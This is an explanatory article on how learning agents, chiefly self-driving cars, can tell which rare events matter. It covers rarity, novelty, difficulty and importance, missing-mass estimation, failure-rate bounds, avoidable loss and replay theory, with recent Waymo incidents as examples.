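# Handling rare situations in learning agents: how to tell which rare events matter

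## Rare events, unusual events and events that matter

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions by a rule it has learned from data or experience. Self-driving cars are the best-known example; others include game-playing programs and some warehouse robots. Such an agent meets a few situations often and many others rarely or never. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what happens. Most of these situations are harmless, and a car that made an emergency stop for every one would be a hazard, but some kill people. The agent, or whoever builds it, therefore needs a way to tell which unusual events call for a response.

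Suppose a plastic bag drifts across a self-driving car's lane on a residential street. A mattress lies on the road some way ahead, and beyond it a parked van half hides a child at the kerb. The bag looks unusual, but the car doesn't need to respond to it. The mattress looks more unusual, and the car should brake or change lanes. Children beside parked vans are a common sight and will appear many times in a large fleet's records, but the car should already be slowing down for this child. A system that ranked the three by how unusual they look would put the child last.

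### Four properties that come apart

An event is rare if it has a low rate under a stated description and measure of exposure, such as miles driven. It is novel if it is unlike the data from which the agent learned. It is hard if the agent makes a mistake in seeing, predicting or acting. It is important if some action other than carrying on as usual would avoid a loss. Any of the four can occur without the other three, as these made-up cases show.

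| Property | What one asks | An event with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | How often does it happen? | A hot-air balloon hangs over the motorway. The training data contain a few dozen balloons, the agent identifies this one correctly, and driving on is right. |
| Novel | Did the training data contain anything like it? | The car moves to a city whose taxis are a model absent from its data. It passes hundreds a day and treats each correctly as a car, with no need to change its driving. |
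| Hard | Does the agent err? | In low evening sun, which the data contain in plenty, the agent takes a moped chained behind a fence for a bicycle. No action depends on the difference. |
| Important | Would another action avoid a loss? | The traffic light ahead turns red. The agent has stopped at a million red lights and stops at this one, but carrying on would cause a crash. |

Whether a situation is rare depends on which situations you count. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes night driving as long-tail because 88% of the thousand nine-second driving scenarios in its dataset come from daytime, but night driving would be routine for a taxi that operates at night.

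Novelty and difficulty are easiest to distinguish in image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that classified 93.7% of its test pictures correctly and brightened the pictures step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the pictures already differed from the training data, but the network still classified most of them correctly. The same network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures on which it had trained, which cannot be novel under any definition. A network's high confidence doesn't rule out novelty or error either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may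 confidently mislabel an airplane if it shares the features that distinguish one animal from the other.

In driving, *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) has a separate class for common scenes that are hard to drive because of weather or light. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. It adds that a system with a single type of sensor may never learn to detect a strongly occluded pedestrian. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "hard" for such cases, where the error comes from an ambiguity that more data cannot remove, and use "rare" for cases with too few training examples. In its wider sense, "hard" means any event on which the agent errs, which includes both kinds.

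Importance is the property most often judged by the other three, and two accidents in 2026 show why they are poor substitutes for it. On 23 January, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and by the company's own model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child had minor injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution.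 NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo's comparison covers braking once the child had appeared, while NHTSA's investigation also covers the seconds before, when perhaps nothing unusual was in view but the car could still have approached more slowly.

In the other accident, the car did detect the unusual event. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water washed it into a creek. Nobody was hurt, and the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. A better detector of strange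 road surfaces would have made no difference, because the car had already detected the water but slowed down when it should have stopped.

Research papers do not always distinguish these properties. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines a safety-critical scenario by collisions, near-collisions and extreme manoeuvres, but lists "corner case", "long-tail event" and "out-of-distribution scenario" as other names for it. An out-of-distribution scenario differs from the training data in a way that makes training results a poor guide. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) found no definition of the long-tail problem. *SAIL* (2026) still found no consistent definition in its own field, predicting the paths of road users, and argues that relying on frequency alone or prediction error alone will overlook critical cases.

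*nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, comes closer to separating unusual events from events that matter. A vision-language model scored its clips from 1 to 10, with instructions to give a lower score when an unusual object does not influence what the car does. A drifting bag that the car ignores would get 3 or 4. But this rule would also lower the score of a clip in which the car wrongly ignored a hazard. The top scores of 9 and 10 go to "extremely rare events" with imminent collision risk or highly atypical hazards, so rarity still affects the score.

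### Why common cases dominate learning

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Given a situation, the policy returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a policy. The agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. For example, in one task from *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022), an agent in a simulated room gets a reward of 1 for lifting the object named in its instruction and 0 for lifting any other.

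The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different situations turn up during training. Suppose situations of kind s turn up with probability p(s), and the policy earns an average reward v(s) in them. Training then tries to raise the sum

J = Σ p(s) · v(s)

over all kinds s. With rewards between 0 and 1, a kind of situation that makes up one millionth of experience can change J by at most one millionth, even if the policy goes from always failing there to never failing. Almost any small gain on ordinary driving is worth more.

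How skewed experience is can often be described by a power law. Rank the kinds of situation from most to least common; under a power law the probability of the kind at rank r is proportional to 1/r^a:

p(r) = (1/Z) · 1/r^a

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger exponent a means a steeper drop. Zipf's law is the case of a = 1 and takes its name from a regularity in language: the second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. For a world with exactly 1,000 kinds of situation, the formula gives these shares of all experience:

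| | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 13.4% | 60.8% |
| Rank 10 | 1.34% | 0.61% |
| Rank 100 | 0.13% | 0.006% |
| Rank 1,000 | 1 in about 7,500 | 1 in about 1.6 million |
| The 10 most common kinds together | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| The 900 least common kinds together | 30.7% | 0.5% |

With a = 1, the agent meets something from the bottom 900 kinds nearly a third of the time, but rarely the same kind twice in a row. With a = 2, it could run for a long time and meet almost nothing but the ten most common kinds. The practical difficulty can arise even if real driving doesn't follow either column exactly. According to *Dash2Sim* (2026), a system that builds driving simulations from dashcam video, each additional hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenes, so rare events become more and more expensive to collect.

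The same weighting affects evaluation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that common situations make up 99% of driving and rare ones 1%. Agent A handles 99.5% of the common situations and 40% of the rare ones, while agent B handles 99% of the common and 90% of the rare. Over 100,000 situations, A fails 1,095 times, 600 of them in rare situations, and B fails 1,090 times, 100 of them in rare situations. Both score 98.9%. If a failure in a rare situation does a hundred times as much harm as one in a common situation, A's failures do 60,495 units of harm and B's do 10,990. A does more than five times as much harm as B, but their average scores are the same. Trained agents show the pattern too. One agent in Chan and colleagues' work looked almost perfect on its training distribution but handled the rarest 10 of its 50 objects properly less than 60% of the time.

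The harm that events cause can have a long tail, which is separate from there being many rare kinds of event. Hector Levesque, in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), imagines someone estimating the average of a trillion numbers by sampling. The estimate looks settled before each of three jumps. The first ten numbers average 100, but around the thousandth draw a value of one million raises the average to about 1,000. After a million draws, a value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000, and after a billion draws, a value of 100 trillion raises it to about 100,000.

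Whether a few rare events cause most of the harm from a hazard depends on how the hazard works. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot attack many people at once, so no single attack adds much to the total. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few large fires may account for most of the forest lost. For hazards like fires, the average loss over past cases can be far too low, no matter how many cases it includes.

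### Measuring a detector

If common cases swamp the rare ones that matter, an obvious remedy is a detector that picks out the cases that matter. A typical detector gives each situation a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of target situations it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-target situations it flags. Whether its alarms are worth acting on depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all situations that are targets.

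Invented numbers again make the point. A car meets a million situations, of which 100 call for a response, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which comes to 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Had 10,000 of the million called for a response, the same detector would have raised 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, and nearly half would have been real. Writing b for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

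share of alarms that are real = TPR · b / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b))

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, half the alarms will be real only if the false-positive rate is also about 1 in 10,000.

Lowering the threshold catches more target situations but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and researchers usually report the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means a perfect ordering. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard distance-based score could pick out dogs as new. The score's AUROC was 0.537.

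The AUROC does not depend on the base rate. If the detector in the invented example outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", its AUROC is 0.97, which would look excellent in a results table, but more than 99% of its alarms are false.

A high score also cannot be interpreted without knowing which events counted as positives. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1 by construction, and counted how many of a classifier's errors it caught. When the novel pictures came from classes the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifier also erred on familiar pictures. It missed more when the novel pictures were altered or deliberately misleading. Even a perfect error detector would not flag a red light at which the agent correctly stops. A detector of importance therefore needs its own test, with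 events sorted by how much a different action would have saved.

An agent's builders would naturally start by estimating how much the agent has not yet seen. They then define importance precisely enough to compute it, and look for candidate events in recorded experience and simulation, while also considering extremes that neither has produced yet. Next, they train on these events and check whether an importance estimator (a rule or learned model that scores situations for importance) still works on new kinds of event. Finally, they decide when the estimator should raise an alarm and what the agent should do in response.

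## Why there are so many rare situations, and how to estimate what is still unseen

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company still considers it impossible to find every edge case, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The industry uses "edge case" to mean a situation that nobody trained the car to handle. These situations have several causes, and more driving helps with some much more than with others.

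### Combinations of features

A driving situation has many features, such as the weather, the light, the road surface, the type of junction and what the nearest pedestrian is doing. With 20 features that can each have 5 values, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. If 4,000 cars drove day and night, and each met a combination new to the whole fleet every second, they would need about 750 years to meet them all.

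In practice some values are far more common than others, and this alone produces a long tail of rare situations. Suppose the features vary independently, and each has one usual value, which it takes 90% of the time, and four unusual values at 2.5% each. The situation in which every feature has its usual value then makes up 12% of driving. Situations with exactly three unusual values make up 19%, but they are spread over 72,960 combinations. Each combination comes up about once in 384,000 situations, so the agent hardly ever meets the same one twice. The frequencies in this example do not follow a power law exactly.

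Counting whole combinations overstates the difficulty if a failure needs only a few features to occur together. A car that overlooks pedestrians in dark clothes on rainy nights will probably overlook them at any type of junction. The same 20 features have only 4,750 pairs of values and 142,500 triples. Each situation contains 1,140 triples, so about 1,500 randomly drawn test situations would cover nearly all of them if all values were equally likely in the test. Under the same conditions, covering the 606 million combinations of six values would take about 320,000 situations. On the road, some values are much rarer, and three independent values that each occur 2.5% of the time will coincide only once in 64,000 situations on average.

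Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found evidence of this in ordinary software: combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they studied in a variety of domains. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which testing all pairs of values could have found between 50% and 97% of faults. According to *Our Research Program*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all or nearly all of the software failures in thousands of reports involved six or fewer variables.

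If no failure needs more than six variables, then testing every combination of six is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues say this holds only if the variables have a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Driving meets neither condition, because speeds and distances vary continuously, and it matters whether a child came into view before or after the car began to brake. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) add in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* that bugs which depend partly on indirect factors seem to need more variables to trigger them.

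Learned systems give a further reason to doubt the few-factor rule, because the evidence for it comes from conventional software. A fault in a conventional program often depends on a few explicit conditions that a programmer wrote. A neural network computes its output from all its inputs together, and tiny changes spread over thousands of pixels can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, although no small group of pixels accounts for the error. NIST lists autonomous systems and machine learning among the applications of combinatorial coverage, which measures how many combinations a test set or dataset contains. Developers can use this measure to find gaps in training data, but that doesn't show that learned systems fail on few features. Still, the two Waymo accidents described earlier involved few factors, at least when described in words. One involved flood water on a fairly fast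 road, and the other involved a child hidden by a double-parked car near a school.

### A changing world and an agent that changes it

A complete record of last year's driving would already be out of date, because builders close lanes, cities repaint junctions, and new kinds of vehicle appear. *Dash2Sim* measures how much one such change can matter. It reconstructs 2,201 work-zone scenes and uses them to test five planners, the programs that choose a car's path. The planners received the positions of surrounding objects directly, so they could not fail by overlooking a cone. When the other traffic replayed its recorded motion, three learned planners, trained on a million scenarios from a standard driving dataset, scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. A rule-based planner scored 53, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored 57.5. The main difficulty was the layout of the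 work zones, which often required the car to leave its normal lane.

The same thing happens outside simulation. In May 2026 a Waymo car near San Mateo, California, drove through traffic cones into a closed freeway lane and accelerated to highway speed, according to a passenger quoted in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Weeks later the company recalled the software on some cars because they had entered freeway construction zones, and kept its cars off highways while it worked on a fix.

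An agent also creates new situations by acting. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. Driverless Waymo cars blocked intersections in the traffic around the show, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Dozens of the cars were stranded in the city's Presidio district, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Several ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the jam. At least two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks, and one, which was empty, caught fire.

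SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a junction where a line of robotaxis sat behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. The drivers behind them took some time to realise that the line was not going to move. Neither records of human driving nor tests with a single car would have prepared anyone for a queue of robotaxis. If the number of robotaxis in a city grows fivefold, the number of pairs that could get in each other's way grows about 25-fold. A single robotaxi can cause similar trouble, for example by stopping abruptly on a freeway, as some Waymos have done according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

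More data from before the change helps little with any of these cases. A fleet operator could record human traffic in San Francisco for years and still have no data on how its own cars would behave in a jam.

### How the description decides what is rare

The number of kinds of situation also depends on how finely one divides them. An ambulance standing in the road with its lights flashing is a common sight in a large city. An ambulance standing on tram tracks in the rain, lights flashing, while a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road may come up once a year. If the description also includes the ambulance's number plate and the exact time, the event will never come up again. In the earlier example, using 3 of the 20 features to describe driving gives 125 kinds of situation, while using all 20 gives 9.5 × 10^13. So when a developer calls an event unprecedented, one should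 ask how detailed the description is.

For choosing actions, it makes sense to describe situations as coarsely as possible while the same response still suits every case a description covers. The description can leave out the number plate but must include the officer's signal, because only the signal affects what the car should do. "Stopped vehicle ahead" is too coarse, because it covers both a delivery van that the car may pass and a fire engine whose hose lies across the next lane. A developer who counted both as the same kind of situation would conclude that the fleet had met it thousands of times, even if no car had ever met the fire engine.

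### Estimating the missing mass

With a rule for sorting situations into kinds, builders can estimate how much they have not seen. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. One might think that a record of past events could say nothing about it, but the kinds that have appeared exactly once provide an estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so it is now called the Good–Turing estimate:

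missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once (singletons). If a fleet logs 10,000 events and finds 400 singletons, the missing mass is about 4%, so the next event has roughly a 1 in 25 chance of being of a new kind.

To see why this works, remove one event from the log and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It will be missing only if the event was a singleton, and that is true of 400 of the 10,000 events. So 4% of the events would have been new to a log that contained all the others. In symbols, a kind with probability p turns up exactly once in N independent observations with probability N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives

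Σ p · (1 − p)^(N−1)

which is the expected missing mass after N − 1 observations.

The estimate works for any number of kinds, however their probabilities are distributed, but it assumes that the observations are independent and that the world stays the same. Fleet records violate both assumptions. If 40 cars stand in the same traffic jam after a fireworks show, the log contains 40 observations of that kind, so it doesn't count as a singleton even though the fleet encountered it on only one evening. This makes the estimate too low. Counting each jam once would help. When the fleet moves to a new city, an estimate based on the previous city may be far off.

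The rule for sorting events into kinds matters just as much. If the description of each event includes number plates, every event is a singleton and the estimate is 100%, whereas if every event counts as "driving", the estimate is zero. Readers therefore need the list of kinds to interpret a figure such as 4%.

Builders can also apply the method to failures alone. If 20 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind of failure is about 0.2%. This estimate does not measure how much harm a new failure would do.

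How quickly further experience shrinks the missing mass depends on how the probabilities fall off. Assume a power law with exponent a above 1 and no limit on the number of kinds. After N observations, the agent will usually have met the kinds whose probability is well above 1/N and missed those well below it. Since probability falls with rank as 1/r^a, the boundary between them lies at a rank proportional to N^(1/a). All the kinds beyond rank r together have a probability proportional to 1/r^(a−1). Substituting the boundary rank for r gives

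missing mass ∝ N^−(1 − 1/a)

The exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent a | 100 times more data cuts the missing mass by a factor of | Extra data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 32 times |
| 2 | 10 | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 100,000 times |

Builders can tell which row applies to them by computing n₁/N at successive points in the log and seeing how fast it falls. If it falls from 4% after 10,000 events to 0.4% after a million, the log fits a = 2. If it falls only to 1.6%, the log fits a = 1.25, and collecting more of the same data will reveal the remaining situations slowly.

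### What a record without failures can show

If a single type of failure, such as a fatal crash, has never happened, we can still estimate an upper bound on its probability. Let p be the probability of the failure on each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, we can reject any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · p ≈ 3 when p is small, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. A thousand trips without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

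Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, worked out what this means for driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the country's roads in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, 3/n must be no larger than that rate:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

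The car must cover all these miles without a death. According to the RAND report, a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list).

Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate. If one death occurs during the test, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total, instead of 275 million, to show that it matches the human death rate. After 200 million miles with no deaths, we could conclude only that the fleet's death rate is probably below 1.5 per 100 million miles, and that limit is still above the human rate.

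The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks is testing a different driving system each time. It can reasonably argue that each version is at least as good as the last, but the 3/n bound doesn't establish this. Miles driven on quiet suburban streets also provide little evidence about freeways. The bound is most useful for checking claims that rest on mileage alone.

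### Fixing failures one at a time

Developers normally respond to a failure by fixing its cause. If they completely fixed every kind of failure the first time it appeared, the remaining failure rate would equal the missing mass of unseen failures. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* and the long discussion beneath it consider whether that rate can come close to zero.

The post first describes a fire insurance company with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It faces claims of around $5 million about once a year, and $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of N million dollars come every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of the fires, but according to the post its expected loss is still infinite, because the infinite part came from fires larger than any it had dealt with. The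 company may even be worse off, since it has removed the medium-sized fires that would have served as a warning.

One reply is that an insurer's losses are bounded. If every building it covers burned down, the bill might be $10 billion, and by the post's formula this would happen about once in 83,000 years. But the example may not need a bound. If the formula gives the frequency of claims of N million dollars *or more*, which is the natural reading, the average loss is finite anyway. Fires above $25 million would then cost an average of $0.6 million a month, which the company can afford. For the average to be infinite, claims of N million or more would have to occur at least once every N months on average.

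The post's author agreed in the discussion that losses are usually bounded, with exceptions such as risks to humanity's survival, and based the argument instead on the number of different failures. A self-driving car might have 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem. The post calculates that such problems can occur in 100^6, or a trillion, places. This counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders, and there are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six. The argument still holds with the smaller number. If all 1.2 billion were equally likely to cause a failure, and repairing one did nothing for the others, more than 99.9% of the risk would remain after a million repairs.

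A commenter objected that there are many such failures, but that this doesn't make them likely. Real cars fail in simpler ways, for example by mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. If a few kinds of failure account for most of the total, repairs will reduce failures quickly at first and more slowly later, as in the table above. With a = 2, the failure rate falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in experience, and enough driving can make it as low as one likes.

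The two sides therefore assume different distributions of failures, and a fleet's records can help decide between them. If almost every failure in the log is the first of its kind, the author's view is roughly right and fixing failures one at a time will achieve little. If most failures are repeats, fixes will remain worthwhile for some time. Neither result would show what happens after the world changes, or whether a fix has introduced a new fault elsewhere.

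Another commenter pointed out that a product need not be perfect to be useful. It might win 1% of its possible market with a failure rate of 0.1%, half at 0.01%, and 99% at 0.001%. On this view, developers only have to get the failure rate below some threshold. But reducing it from 0.1% to 0.001% by repairing each kind of failure as it appears would take 10,000 times as much experience if a = 2, and 10 billion times as much if a = 1.25.

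A repair is more useful if it also covers similar failures that have not happened yet. Franklin Trujillo, who leads the team expanding Waymo into new cities, told the New York Times that the company wants its cars to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". In the same article, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, says that the cars often fail to recognise that they are in a novel situation and so don't ask for help. He thinks Waymo has not solved the underlying problem and instead hands control to a remote human operator. This can also fail, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when the cars could not reach a human to guide them, according to SFist.

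### Rare per mile, weekly per fleet

Early in 2025 Waymo had about 700 cars on the road. The Star reports that by the summer of 2026 it had nearly 4,000 in 15 metropolitan areas and was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week. Something that happens to a car once in ten years of service would happen about 70 times a year in the smaller fleet and about 400 in the larger one. Something that happens on one trip in a million would happen about every two weeks. Waymo says its cars handle "one in a million events" every week.

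Fleet growth on this scale can hide a fall in the rate of edge cases. A Waymo spokesperson said that the rate was falling as the company expanded. Even if the rate per car had halved, a fleet nearly six times as large would encounter almost three times as many edge cases. Waymo has issued three federal recalls for software problems since December, compared with three in the 22 months before that. These counts don't establish whether the rate is falling, because they depend on how readily a company files recalls, and the spokesperson described the recent ones as proactive.

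In a letter of 8 July to the developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" wrote the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison. A car may drive thousands of miles without coming across such a scene, but a city's emergency services attend them every day, and a large fleet will keep meeting them. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about crowds. He said that tens of thousands of people at a marathon or a festival are part of a normal weekend in a big city, so these are edge cases for the cars but not necessarily for transportation.

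Waymo foresaw the 4 July fireworks, but not how its cars would cope with the traffic. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where passengers could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Even so, reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the show began.

Averages per mile also don't show when many cars fail together. Cars that run the same software and depend on the same remote staff are likely to fail at the same moment. A power cut as large as the one in December is very rare per mile driven, but that one left nearly 1,600 Waymos stopped all over the city for at least two minutes.

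## Defining which rare events matter

An agent's builders can't tell which situations deserve attention just from an estimate of how much the agent has not yet seen. They also need a measure of importance, and decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, provides one. It rates an action by its expected loss, which is the loss in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. An event is important if the choice of action makes a large difference to this sum.

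### Avoidable loss

Write E[loss | s, a] for the expected loss if the agent takes action a in situation s. The avoidable loss is

A(s) = E[loss | s, carry on] − minₐ E[loss | s, a]

The first term is the expected loss if the agent carries on as usual, and the second is the lowest expected loss among the available actions. Carrying on is one of those actions, so the avoidable loss cannot be negative. It is zero whenever carrying on is best, even if the scene is strange or the outcome is bad.

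The second term includes any loss the response itself causes. An emergency stop for a drifting bag risks a collision from behind, so the best response is to drive on. The formula also compares the best response with carrying on as normal. A weaker response may fail to prevent most of the loss, as happened when the Waymo car in San Antonio only slowed down for flood water.

Avoidable loss changes from second to second. Easing off the accelerator before a child steps out from behind a van removes much of the risk, but hardly any action helps once the child is a metre from the bumper. A detector that raises an alarm only once the danger is obvious may therefore be too late to prevent most of the loss.

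To decide what to prepare for, builders also need to know how often a situation will arise. If it occurs r times per mile, the fleet will drive m miles, and preparing costs C, then

value of preparing = r · m · A − C

This assumes that a prepared agent makes the best response. The table applies both formulas to the bag, the mattress and the hidden child on the residential street, and to a meteor about to hit the car. The fleet plans to drive 10 million miles, and all the numbers are invented.

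| Event | Expected loss if the car carries on | Expected loss under the best response | Avoidable loss | Occurrences in 10 million miles | Total avoidable loss | Cost of preparing | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 20,000 | −20,000 |
| Mattress | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 20 | 38,000 | 50,000 | −12,000 |
| Hidden child | 500 | 100 | 400 | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,700,000 |
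| Meteor | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

For a car already on the street, the mattress ranks above the child because driving into the mattress would almost certainly do damage, whereas most children stay on the kerb. The figures for the child assume that hitting one counts as a loss of 5 million units and that slowing down cuts the chance of a collision from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. For builders deciding what to work on, the child ranks first by a wide margin because that situation arises 250 times as often. The meteor is the most severe event, but it scores zero on both measures of importance.

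Responding to the mattress is worthwhile whenever a car meets one, but preparing specially for it would be a net loss for this fleet. For a fleet planning to drive 100 million miles, the same preparation would produce a net gain of 330,000 units.

When deciding what to prepare for, "carry on as usual" should mean whatever the agent would do without the preparation, and the first term of the formula should be the expected loss under that behavior. A red light matters a great deal to a car approaching it, but a car that already stops at every red light gains nothing from more training on them. The table assumes that the unprepared car drives on in all four cases.

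Builders must also choose how much effort to put into planning for each event. *Uncertainty and Denial*, which models the value that people place on information, values planning in the same way as the formula above, as the event's probability times the gain from planning, minus the effort, which is required whether or not the event occurs. In that model, more planning brings a larger gain. Suppose, for illustration, that c units of effort bring a gain of 200√c if the event occurs. An event with a probability of 10% then justifies 100 units of effort, while one with a probability of 1% justifies only 1. With these diminishing returns, an event ten times as rare justifies a hundredth of the effort, unless the loss at stake is larger.

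### Gain times need

In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw derived a similar product while studying memory. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, often fire in sequences that represent other parts of the maze, which neuroscientists call replay. Mattar and Daw asked which memories an ideal learner should replay if it cannot replay them all.

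In their model, each replay updates the estimated value of one action in one state, and

value of a replay = gain × need

Need is the expected number of future visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. Gain is the extra reward per visit that comes from the change in policy:

gain = Σₐ Q(a) · π_new(a) − Σₐ Q(a) · π_old(a)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a after the update, and π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities of choosing a before and after the update. The two factors multiply because the update changes the policy in only one state, so the agent collects the gain once per visit. *Exploring replay* explains that an update matters if it changes how the agent behaves.

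Suppose an agent at a junction believes that turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 8, and it always picks the better option. These are the gains from four possible updates:

| What the replay reveals | Size of the surprise | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left is worth 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Right is worth 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Right is worth 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Left is worth 2 | 8 | 6 |

The most surprising memory has no value, because the agent was going to turn left anyway, but an agent that replayed its most surprising memories first would start with it.

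Gain corresponds to the avoidable loss that preparation can remove, and need corresponds to the rate. Unlike the rate, need depends on where the agent is now and gives less weight to later visits. Mattar and Daw's simulations multiply the weight of a visit by 0.9 for every step of delay, so a visit 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent as much as an immediate one. This discounting suits a rat about to run through a maze. But a car's builders care almost as much about a crash next year as about one tomorrow, so they should use the plain rate or discount very little.

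The theory predicts some of what animals do. In one simulation, an agent replayed the end of a track after receiving a shock there. Rats in an earlier experiment had also replayed the shock zone, even though they then stayed away from it. This replay is valuable because it teaches the animal what to avoid.

Gain times need seems to explain human replay only partly. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning would help more. After seeing the result, however, they tended to replay paths they had visited less often in the recent past, which suggests that replay also preserves memories. The formula omits this benefit, but an agent that never revisits a rare situation may forget how to handle it.

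### Sampling extreme outcomes

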